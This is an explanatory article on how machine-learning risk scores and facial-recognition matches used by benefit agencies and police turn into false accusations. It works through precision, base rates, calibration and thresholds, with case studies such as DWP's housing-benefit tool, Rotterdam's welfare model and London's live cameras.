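# Machine-learning predictions in government enforcement: how errors become false accusations and where to set the threshold

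## What happens between a prediction and an enforcement action?

Tax offices, benefit agencies, border authorities and police forces use machine-learning models to help decide whom to investigate, stop or arrest. These models find patterns in past cases, such as benefit claims that inspectors have already checked, and apply them to new ones, producing a number for each person or photograph. Staff rely on the number because they cannot examine everybody. An agency may pay out on hundreds of thousands of claims, and a detective with a blurred CCTV still cannot look through millions of custody photographs. Sometimes the number is misleading and flags someone who has done nothing wrong. How much harm this does depends on several steps between the number and the authority's action, most of which people and office procedures control.

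### From records to a flag

Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts claims help with her rent. The agency combines her claim form with records from other offices: her employer's payroll reports, her entry in the address register, and her earlier claims. Some months earlier, the agency's analysts trained a model on old claims that investigators had marked as correct or wrong, to identify which combinations of entries tended to go with wrong claims. The model now uses the woman's records to give her claim a score of 0.17. The score should rise with the chance that the claim is wrong.

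Someone must set a threshold before the agency can act on the claimant's score of 0.17. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the usual rule in its simplest form, which is to act only if the score is at or above the threshold. The agency would flag the claimant at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.20, even though her claim is the same. A flag means that the agency selects her for attention because of her score, before anyone has established wrongdoing.

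An office can also start from the number of files its investigators have time for. If they can take 500 a month, the office sorts the month's claims by score and sends them the top 500, and the 500th score becomes the threshold. Whether the woman is flagged then depends partly on who else claimed that month. Singh and colleagues combine the two approaches. They calculate one threshold from the weight the office gives to each kind of error and to gaps between groups, and another just high enough to keep the caseload within capacity, then use the higher of the two. An office with spare capacity therefore does not fill it with weak cases. In their tests on three datasets, the capacity limit set the threshold in more than 80 per cent of the configurations. That share depends on how tight they made the limits, and they were not observing a working agency, but the result suggests that staffing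 can determine who comes under scrutiny before anyone has weighed the harms.

After the model flags a case, an official opens the file. The payroll report for March shows more income than the woman declared. The official might recognise that her employer paid two months' wages together, which is common, and close the case. A more cautious official would write to her and ask for payslips. A hurried one might treat the flag and the mismatch as proof and demand repayment.

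### A chance of a violation, or a likeness between two faces

The claimant's score estimates the probability that the claim is wrong. If the model is well calibrated, about 17 in 100 claims that score 0.17 should turn out to be wrong. Tax offices use the same kind of score to look for under-reported income.

Face-matching software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database, according to a briefing on police use from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the police system disregards scores below a minimum set between 0 and 1. Some British forces set it at 0.6 for live cameras. A score of 0.6 is a position on the software's own scale, not a 60 per cent chance that both faces belong to one person, and another maker's product may give the same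 two pictures a different score.

British police use facial recognition in three ways. In a retrospective search, an operator uploads a picture from CCTV, a phone or social media, and the software lists the most similar images in the Police National Database. The operator checks the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officers. In live facial recognition, cameras on a street or at a station entrance scan passers-by, and the software compares them with a watchlist of wanted people. It alerts nearby officers to a possible match, and they decide what to do. A few forces also let officers photograph people with a mobile app, mainly to identify those who cannot or will not give a name.

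The two kinds of score leave investigators with different questions. A benefit agency knows who the claimant is and needs to find out whether she has broken a rule, while a detective with a CCTV image usually knows what happened and needs to find out who did it. With a live camera, even a correct match may not reveal an offence. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested 7 of them for breaching court orders or notification requirements. If the software identified all 86 correctly, the other 79 stops were not software errors, because officers still had to find out whether each person had broken a condition.

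### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its model flags 1,200 of the wrong claims and 2,940 of the correct ones. Each claim falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is wrong or correct and whether the model flagged it. "Positive" here means only that the model flagged the claim.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
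|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,200 true positives | 2,940 false positives | 4,140 |
| No flag | 800 false negatives | 95,060 true negatives | 95,860 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong, is 2 per cent (2,000 of 100,000). The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that the model flags, is 3 per cent (2,940 of 98,000). Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 29 per cent (1,200 of 4,140). The model flags 60 per cent of the wrong claims and misses the other 800, so its false negative rate is 40 per cent.

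The false positive rate is easily confused with precision, and the mistake matters a great deal to the people flagged. If an agency reports a false positive rate of 3 per cent, a minister or caseworker may conclude that 97 in 100 flags are sound, when 71 in 100 fall on correct claims. Both figures describe the same 2,940 wrongly flagged people, and they differ because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because a model that never flagged anybody would score 98 per cent, higher than this model's 96.3 per cent.

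Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the agency lowers it from 0.15 to 0.10, it also flags the claims that scored in between, which include some of the 800 wrong claims it had been missing and some of the 95,060 correct claims it had been leaving alone. If it raises the threshold to 0.20, it stops flagging our shift worker and others like her, but also some people whose claims are wrong. At the extremes, the agency flags all 98,000 correct claims or misses all 2,000 wrong ones. A better model reduces this tradeoff by pushing the scores of correct and wrong claims further apart, but can't eliminate it while some honest claims look like wrong ones on paper. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

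A wrong claim is also not necessarily fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law article on fraud detection in American benefit programmes, gives the general definition of welfare fraud as intentional misrepresentation or omission to obtain benefits for which a person is not eligible. Gilman argues that before the pandemic, most of what passed for fraud was honest mistakes under complicated rules, or theft by others in the system, such as agency caseworkers. The 1,200 true positives may therefore include people who misread a form. A model that learned only from claims marked correct or wrong has no information about intent, so somebody has to establish intent separately before calling a claimant a fraudster. Gilman attributes most present-day benefits fraud, however, to criminal syndicates, and cites an official estimate that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion from US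 unemployment insurance during the pandemic, 11 to 15 per cent of everything the programme paid out.

### From a request for documents to an arrest

The mildest response an authority can make to a flag is a letter asking for documents. The other responses, in increasing severity, are an interview, home visit or tax audit, a hold on payments during the inquiry, a demand for repayment, a financial penalty, and prosecution. Police responses range from questioning someone in the street to detention and then arrest. Answering a request for payslips may take a claimant an afternoon, but if her payments are stopped, she may be unable to pay the rent before anyone has read her reply.

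Flag, suspicion, accusation and sanction are different stages of escalation, though people often use the words loosely. A flag is a fact about a score. A suspicion is an official's belief, for reasons the official could state, that a particular person may have broken a rule. An accusation begins when the authority treats the person as a wrongdoer, and a sanction is the penalty it then imposes. An authority can accuse someone without using the word. It makes a false accusation whenever it treats an innocent person as a wrongdoer through a demand, a penalty, a stopped payment, detention or arrest.

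On these definitions, the 2,940 false positives in the example are not yet false accusations. The same model could lead to no false accusations if officials looked into every flag and quietly closed the files of honest claimants, or to 2,940 if the office sent a repayment demand with each flag. Michigan came close to the second arrangement. Its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, worked largely by fixed rules rather than a learned score, but the steps after the flag are the same. Over two years from 2013, Gilman reports, the state used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong.

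British police procedure requires a person to check a facial-recognition match before an arrest. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, an official document on the software behind the national database search, classes the results as intelligence, not evidence, so they may guide an inquiry but cannot prove a case. Users and investigators have to compare the faces themselves. Officers can also use judgement when a live camera raises an alert. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct and that these led to 962 arrests, so more than half of the correct alerts did not lead to an arrest.

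The procedure protects people only if officers know it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on retrospective facial recognition searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence, or that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. Those investigators could treat a flag as grounds for arrest.

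### Who uses such scores in 2026

Face searches are now routine in British policing. POST reports 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives a figure of 291,341 for the year to 31 March 2026. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its article draws on the inspectorate's findings. About 74 per cent of those searches, or some 215,000, returned at least one possible match, but this figure does not show how often the right person was on the list. Each search runs against a very large collection, which the Cognitec evaluation puts at about 19 million custody images and POST at more than 16.5 million facial records.

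Live facial recognition cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and 13 of the 43 police forces there were using them by March 2026. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and it says a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests. Its immigration enforcement arm plans to use more live facial recognition at ports. In November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police use of facial recognition, an independent watchdog, and a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027.

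The largest recent US step against fraud in public programmes is the National Fraud Detection Center, which the Department of Justice (2026) launched on 24 August 2026. It is a prosecutor-led team whose job is to generate criminal leads by combining information held by separate agencies. Its members include the FBI, the tax authority's criminal investigators and the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of a dozen departments and agencies. It is unclear how far the center relies on machine learning. The launch announcement mentions "analytical capabilities" and shared technology, and the law firm FBT Gibbons' *A warning and a roadmap* notes that the department's planning memorandum never expressly uses the term "artificial intelligence", though the firm thinks the plan fits a wider move towards machine learning. Maxman and St. Julien (2026), in *DOJ Launches National Fraud Detection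 Center*, likewise see the center as part of the department's growing reliance on data analytics and AI-assisted review. The fraud division that runs the center has about 500 people, but as of early December the center had published no results, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fraud Division Arrived Before Its Budget Did* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell how many leads it has produced or how many of them pointed at innocent people.

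Federal News Network's *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (2026) reports that two other American agencies, the Education Department and the agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, are promoting data-driven fraud prevention over "pay-and-chase", the practice of paying first and recovering the money later. Prevention spares the government the difficult work of recovering money, but when a flag is wrong and the agency holds the payment, the claimant goes without the money while the agency checks. At least 30 per cent of Americans take part in some safety-net programme, by Gilman's count, and most of the rest will eventually face the same kind of screening through the tax system, Social Security or Medicare.

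## How many of the people flagged have done nothing wrong?

In the example of 100,000 claims, 71% of the flags were for people whose claims were correct. That share depends on how well the model separates wrong claims from correct ones and how common wrong claims are among the people the agency screens.

Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of wrong claims that the model flags) and *f* for the false positive rate. Wrong claims that the model flags make up *b* × *d* of everyone screened, and correct claims that it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

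precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With a base rate of 2 per cent, a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent, the share of flagged claims that are correctly flagged is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.0294), or 29 per cent. The table below changes only the base rate, keeping the same model and 100,000 claims.

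| Base rate | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 | 2,400 | 83% | 89.6% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,940 | 29% | 96.3% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 2,997 | 2% | 97.0% |

This model is 20 times as likely to flag a wrong claim as a correct one (60 per cent against 3 per cent), so the odds that a claim is wrong are 20 times as high once it is flagged. At a base rate of 20 per cent, odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1. At 0.1 per cent, odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, so the flagged claim is still very unlikely to be wrong. A flagged claim is more likely to be wrong than correct only if the base rate is above about 4.8 per cent.

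When wrong claims are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent, a model that caught every wrong claim would still have a precision of only 3 per cent. To make half its flags correct while catching 60 per cent of wrong claims, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.06 per cent.

### What "97 per cent accurate" leaves out

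A supplier could truthfully call this model "97 per cent accurate" in two senses. The phrase could mean that the model clears 97 in 100 correct claims, which is true in every row of the table, including the one where most flags are right. It could also mean that 97 in 100 of all the model's decisions are right, which is true only in the bottom row, where 98 in 100 flags are wrong. Overall accuracy rises down the table while precision (the share of flags that are right) falls sharply, because nearly all of the model's right decisions are correct claims it didn't flag.

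That credit doesn't help a claimant who has just received a letter. She needs to know the model's precision, which she can't work out without the base rate for the group the agency actually screened. A model tested on claims that caseworkers already found suspicious will look much more precise than the same model run on every claim in the country. Its detection and false positive rates may also change, so the table shows the direction of the effect but only roughly its size.

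### Per face, per alert and per stop

Police use live facial recognition to look for people who are rarer than one in a thousand, yet nearly all its alerts in London are correct. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and got 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. Correct alerts came to about 0.07 per cent of faces. Precision is high because the false alert rate is so low. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives it as 0.0003 per cent of faces, thousands of times lower than the 3 per cent in the table above.

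Police and campaigners can describe the same 10 false alerts using very different rates. A commuter needs the rate per face, which gives her chance of a false alert on one walk past the camera, about 1 in 300,000. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the rate per alert, about 1 in 200. For someone an officer has stopped, the relevant rate is the share of people stopped who were misidentified. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers left four of the ten misidentified people alone and spoke briefly to the other six. If officers stopped at least the 962 people they arrested, and at most everyone with a correct alert, then between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

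The British Transport Police, by contrast, scanned more than 330,000 faces with facial recognition cameras at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology.

| | Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | British Transport Police, station trial reported in June 2026 |
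|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | about 0.0003% | about 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 0.5% | 100% |
| Wrong people per person stopped | 0.3% to 0.6% | 100%, if officers stopped the person |

The two rates per face are almost the same, but the rates per alert differ about as much as they could. Either nobody on the watchlist walked through the stations, or the cameras missed them. One alert is far too few to estimate how precise the stations' cameras would be in the long run. A trial in Croydon, however, suggests that location and watchlist matter a great deal. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Met's fixed cameras there scanned 470,000 people and also produced one false alert. The force had chosen Croydon for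 its high crime rate, and the trial led to 173 arrests.

The South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives the 2025 total as 12 false alerts among more than three million faces.

These counts may treat unconfirmed alerts as correct. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 55 alerts from five city-centre deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. It records none as false but marks three as both true and "unconfirmed", which suggests that officers never established who those people were. The false share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 5 per cent.

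Many correct alerts lead to no arrest, as at the Notting Hill Carnival. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 33 alerts, none of them false, from four London deployments between 6 and 8 January. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is a fair point about how many people the police stop for little result, but it concerns who is on the watchlist, and better software would not change that.

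### The British housing-benefit tool

Benefit agencies screen for something much more common than a wanted person, but their flags are wrong far more often. The best-documented British case is a risk model for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run the benefit under the national Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). From 2020, DWP sent each council a monthly file that ranked every live claim in its area by risk and marked for attention those among the 400,000 highest-scoring nationwide. DWP paid councils for a fixed number of reviews, so the budget in effect set the threshold. In each review, the council rechecked the whole claim and asked the claimant for evidence.

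The model is simple by current standards. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021) explains to councils that it uses logistic and linear equations to estimate how likely a claim is to end or shrink. The equations use details such as the claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy, number of dependants and size of award.

DWP justified the national launch with a 2019 pilot in 16 councils. Its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) reports that 64 per cent of high-risk reviews changed the claimant's entitlement, compared with 22 per cent of medium-risk ones. Its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2024* (2023) reports much worse results from the first two years of real use.

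| | Reviews completed | Claimant had received too much | Claimant had received too little | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 88,800 | 26% | 9% | 34% |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 177,000 | 28% | 9% | 37% |

Councils found nothing to change in 66 per cent of reviews in the first period and 63 per cent in the second, about 170,000 reviews in all. Precision was 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in the pilot as in these two periods.

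The better-known figure, 200,000 people over three years, comes from a June 2024 Guardian report based on data that Big Brother Watch obtained from DWP. The group's own post, *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), says that only one in three people reviewed was receiving the wrong amount and that the needless checks cost about £4.4 million. At DWP's rate of £21.43 a review, that would pay for about 205,000 checks, which is consistent with the 200,000 figure. The three-year total may be too low, since the first two periods account for 170,000 and the scheme became compulsory for councils in the third year. The post also claims that "hundreds of thousands" of innocent people go through these reviews every year, which is more than DWP's figures support for either period in the table.

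A weak model may not fully explain why the pilot looked so much better, because results from DWP's other checks fell similarly. In 2019 councils reviewed self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, a group that DWP picked by a fixed rule, and 75 per cent of the reviews changed the award. In the next two periods, when DWP used somewhat different rules to choose self-employed claimants, only 18 and 12 per cent of reviews did so. The pandemic may have made reviews less thorough, and DWP warned councils that poor record-keeping could understate their results. The fixed quota probably contributed to the fall too. DWP kept selecting the top 400,000 while the number of people on Housing Benefit shrank, which would have lowered the effective threshold and brought in less promising cases. Even so, an agency should expect a drop between a small trial and national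 use, and measure it before quoting the trial's figure as the tool's performance.

The model did better than chance. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates, from a specialist team's checks on a sample of claims, that 18 in 100 Housing Benefit claims were paid at the wrong amount, down from 20 the year before. If the rate was similar in 2021–22, the model found wrong claims about twice as often as random selection would have. A flag would then have multiplied the odds that a claim was wrong by two to three, compared with 20 in the hypothetical example. This fairly weak signal still reached a precision of one in three because wrong payments were already common.

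### A change, an overpayment or a fraud

"Fraud and error" covers people in very different positions. DWP calls an overpayment fraud when the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand the effect of doing so, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without that evidence or suspicion, it is claimant error. If the department, a council or the tax office caused the mistake, it is official error, and the claimant may have done everything right.

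DWP tells councils that the housing-benefit model selects claims where a change of circumstances is likely, whether or not the change has led to an overpayment. A change can mean that the claimant should have been getting more money. In that case the flag was correct and the review helped her, but she counts towards the same 37 per cent as someone who hid a second income.

Precision therefore falls as the definition of a hit gets stricter. In 2021–22 it was 37 per cent for any change and 28 per cent for overpayments, so about 72 in 100 people reviewed had been receiving the right amount or too little. It must have been lower still for fraud. In DWP's 2026 estimates, fraud made up 58 per cent of the money overpaid in Housing Benefit (3.6 per cent of spending, out of 6.2 per cent overpaid). If the same proportion held for the number of overpayments that councils found in 2021–22, about 16 in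 100 flags would have led to a suspected fraud. This estimate is rough because it applies a later year's share of money to a count of people, but it is a better guide than the one-in-three headline figure to how often a flagged claimant had committed fraud.

The way councils record results, by contrast, makes the tool look more precise. When a claimant doesn't answer a request for information and the council stops her benefit, DWP lets the council count the case as a successful review, recorded as a decrease in benefit, so an honest person who missed a letter can count as a true positive. DWP also credits the review with any change that arrives while the review is open, whatever the cause.

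Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024) describes a single mother of three in temporary accommodation whose council ended her benefit in 2021 because she had not supplied information. She built up more than £20,000 of rent arrears, and after she began legal proceedings the council agreed to pay her £19,000. Her lawyers suspect, but have not shown, that the risk score prompted the inquiry. If it did, DWP's rule would have allowed the council to count the loss of her benefit as a success for the tool.

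### When one hit in three is good enough

DWP can reasonably argue that a flag only starts a check, and that a cheap check can be worth making even if it usually finds nothing. Councils in the pilot spent an average of 24 minutes on each review, but DWP paid them for 57 minutes to allow for complicated cases, appeals and debt collection. At £21.43 each, the 265,800 reviews in the first two periods cost about £5.7 million and found roughly 73,000 overpayments. The average overpayment in the pilot was £1,362. If that held nationally, councils found about £99 million in overpayments, and collecting even two-thirds of it would have recovered more than ten times the cost of the reviews. The reviews also found people who were owed money.

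This calculation would justify almost any tool. On the same assumptions, reviews pay for themselves if about one in 40 finds an overpayment, so DWP could defend a model whose flags were wrong 97 times in 100. The £21.43 covers the council's work but not the claimant's time, her worry, or what happens to her if the process goes badly.

How much a review burdens a claimant who has done nothing wrong depends largely on what the council does when she is slow to reply. In *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, Test Valley Borough Council tells people chosen for review in 2026–27 that they are not suspected of hiding anything, but warns that it will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month. The review may only take up an evening for an organised claimant with her papers to hand, but it could put her rent at risk if she is in hospital when the letter arrives. If councils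 chased missing replies by phone and kept paying in the meantime, a hit rate of one in three would be much easier to defend.

The defence also depends on what else the agency could do with the same staff. DWP's fixed-rule data matching changed entitlement in only 16 per cent of cases in both periods, so the risk model did better. But an agency could apparently do about as well without a risk score, by reviewing every pension-age claimant who is not on another qualifying income-related benefit. In the 2026 sample, 28 in 100 of these claimants were receiving too much Housing Benefit, the same rate that the model's flags achieved in 2021–22. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the specialist team may find mistakes that a busy council would miss.

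DWP later dropped the requirement to follow the order of the risk scores and funded 368,104 reviews, enough to cover nearly all pension-age claims of this type (*Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026*, 2025). Councils now receive £30.13 a review, including £2.68 towards telling every claimant the outcome, even when nothing has changed (*Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027*, 2026). DWP still sends out the scores, but a pensioner who gets a review letter now has less reason to think a computer selected her.

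## Does a score of 80 per cent mean an 80 per cent chance?

A score of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance only if about 80 in 100 people with that score turn out to be true cases. Software produces a number between 0 and 1 whether or not this holds. To test it, the agency takes old cases that its analysts kept out of the training data, groups those with similar scores, and compares each group's average score with its share of true cases. The table shows this comparison for an invented model and 10,000 people.

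| Score | People | Average score | True cases expected | True cases found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 360 | 6% |
| 20% to 40% | 1,500 | 30% | 450 | 390 | 26% |
| 40% to 60% | 900 | 50% | 450 | 360 | 40% |
| 60% to 80% | 600 | 70% | 420 | 300 | 50% |
| Over 80% | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 600 | 60% |

The low scores are about right, but the high ones are much too high. An official who read the scores as probabilities would expect 100 innocent people among the 1,000 in the bottom row, but there are 400.

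Analysts often summarise such a table in one figure, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between predicted and observed percentages, weighted by the number of people in each group. Here it is only 6.3 percentage points, mainly because 6,000 of the people are in the top row, where nobody gets a letter. An agency that acts on scores above 80 per cent should look at the gap for those scores, which is 30 points.

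Good calibration is different from good ranking. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would make the probabilities wrong but keep the order, so an office that investigates the top 500 cases would open the same files. A model that gave everybody the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to investigate. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than coin-tossing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC is no evidence that a score of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance. Calibration matters when staff read the score as a probability, or when the agency works out its threshold from the harm of each error.

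### Where the overconfidence comes from

Fraud is rare, and a model trained on 98 correct claims for every 2 wrong ones may learn little about the wrong ones, so analysts often rebalance the training data. Suppose the agency with 100,000 claims keeps all 2,000 wrong ones and a random 2,000 of the 98,000 correct ones. Only one in 49 correct claims remains, so the model learns odds of a claim being wrong that are 49 times too high. If it gives a claim a score of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, the odds among all the agency's claims are 4 to 49, which is about a 7.5 per cent chance that the claim is wrong.

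*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a study of medical prediction, found that rebalancing did not improve the ranking and made models strongly overestimate risk, especially for rarer events. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested models built from decision trees on five public datasets. Discarding common cases at random raised the average calibration error from 5.2 to 18.6 points, while adding synthetic rare cases (SMOTE) raised it only to 6.1. In the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding cases raised the error from under 1 point to almost 40, though mostly because it left only about 50 cases to learn from. A popular measure of how well a model picks out rare cases improved under both methods, so an analyst relying on it would have thought rebalancing had helped.

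The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. A model is trained on what investigators wrote down, so at best a score of 60 per cent means that they would record a violation in 60 of 100 such cases. DWP lets councils count some unanswered letters as successful reviews, and a model trained on those results would partly predict who doesn't answer letters. A calibration test would not reveal this, because it compares the scores with the same records.

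Prisons and probation services have the same difficulty with the similar scores they use to predict reoffending. Some of their tools count a new arrest as reoffending, although an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more than others. Singh and Castillo (2026) write in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that even a return to prison does not always mean someone has reoffended, because courts are slow and sometimes jail people for crimes they committed before their first sentence. To get reliable outcome data for Catalonia's prisons, Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into a set of rules, and refined the rules until the results matched the judgements of justice department researchers.

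A model that works well where it was built can also be unreliable where an authority uses it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, examines OxRec, a formula that Dutch probation staff have used since 2018 to estimate the chance of reoffending. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch also used it on suspects and people serving sentences outside prison, and changed the definitions of 11 of its 13 inputs. For example, they counted volunteering and looking after children as having a job. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands.

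When a check showed that OxRec's scores were too high for Dutch clients, the developer lowered everybody's score in the same way and kept the Swedish weights. The probation service also didn't want to use migration background, so the formula gave every client 30.75 per cent of the weight for that factor, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. That may work for a population average, but it is wrong for nearly every individual.

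The programmers then swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and nobody noticed for seven years. The inspectorate estimates that these faults together put about 21 per cent of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, with 14 per cent rated too low and 7 per cent too high. It simulated every possible combination of answers, so the share among real clients may differ. The probation service paused OxRec in February 2026.

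### A likeness is not a probability

Face-matching scores measure likeness and are not meant to be probabilities. *Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2024) reports that the score for two photographs of the same person can vary with lighting, expression, head position and camera noise.

Two face images may look alike because they show the same person, or because many people have similar features. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, shows with simulated data that a similarity score is inadequate as forensic evidence unless the calculation also accounts for how typical the features are in the relevant population.

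The size of the database also matters. Suppose half of all pairs of photographs of the same person score at least 0.8, and only one in a million pairs of different people do. A search of 19 million custody images would still return about 19 strangers, and it would return the right man only half the time, even if he were in the database. Each image on the list would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being him. The National Academies report that, with good photographs, leading 2023 algorithms found the correct entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database. Accuracy falls sharply when the picture is poor, as CCTV stills often are. The US Department of Justice advises police to consider carefully whether to show staff the similarity scores.

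### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. It is the best-documented example of its kind because the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the model and published a reconstruction in 2023. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains the findings.

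The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran these through 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

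The training data covered about 12,700 past investigations, and investigators had recorded some kind of "illegality" in around half of them. In a random sample of recipients the figure was about 21 per cent. If that were the only difference between the two groups, a score of 80 per cent would have meant about a 52 per cent chance of "illegality". The true correction could be larger or smaller, because many of the cases came from anonymous tips or from campaigns against particular groups, so the people in the data were unusual in other ways too. "Illegality" was also a broad label, as the city said the aim was to find unreported changes quickly, including those that meant someone was receiving too little.

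In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If 21 per cent of people picked at random had broken a rule, that suggests about 32 per cent of those the model selected had, a rate similar to that of the British housing-benefit tool. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's ranking performance for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but about two in three of the people selected would still have broken no rule, which makes selection by the model weak grounds for searching somebody's home.

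The reporters tested how single characteristics affected the score by changing one in each copy of the training data. For instance, everybody was a man in one copy and a woman in another. They counted a person as flagged if the score was in the range of the top tenth.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Poor Dutch instead of good | 2.2 times as likely |
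| Age alone, across its range | average score moves between 0.45 and 0.56 |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | more than 5 times as likely |

None of these changes involves anything the person did, but that doesn't prove the higher scores were mistaken. If young recipients broke the rules more often, a well-calibrated model would score them higher, and the city withheld the outcomes that would have shown whether they did. A stronger objection to young recipients' scores is that they were based on too little data. Age was the model's most important input, yet its training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

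Braun and colleagues report that Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says the city stopped using it in early 2022 and later abandoned a replacement because it could not rule out bias through inputs such as language skills. The entry also says the algorithm did not process age. Braun and colleagues had the model file, in which age was the leading input, so their account is more credible.

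### Equally accurate models can flag different people

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives our shift worker a score of 17 per cent. The agency still doesn't know whether her claim is wrong, because out of 100 people whose records look like hers, 83 have correct claims and 17 have wrong ones. This uncertainty is about her particular case, and her payslips could resolve it.

Her score is also uncertain because a slightly different sample or method might have produced a very different one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models trained on the same 400 artificial cases. They give the same yes-or-no answer for everybody, but one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40.0 per cent. Calibration tests don't remove this uncertainty, because two models can both be right on average about a group while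 giving the same member different scores.

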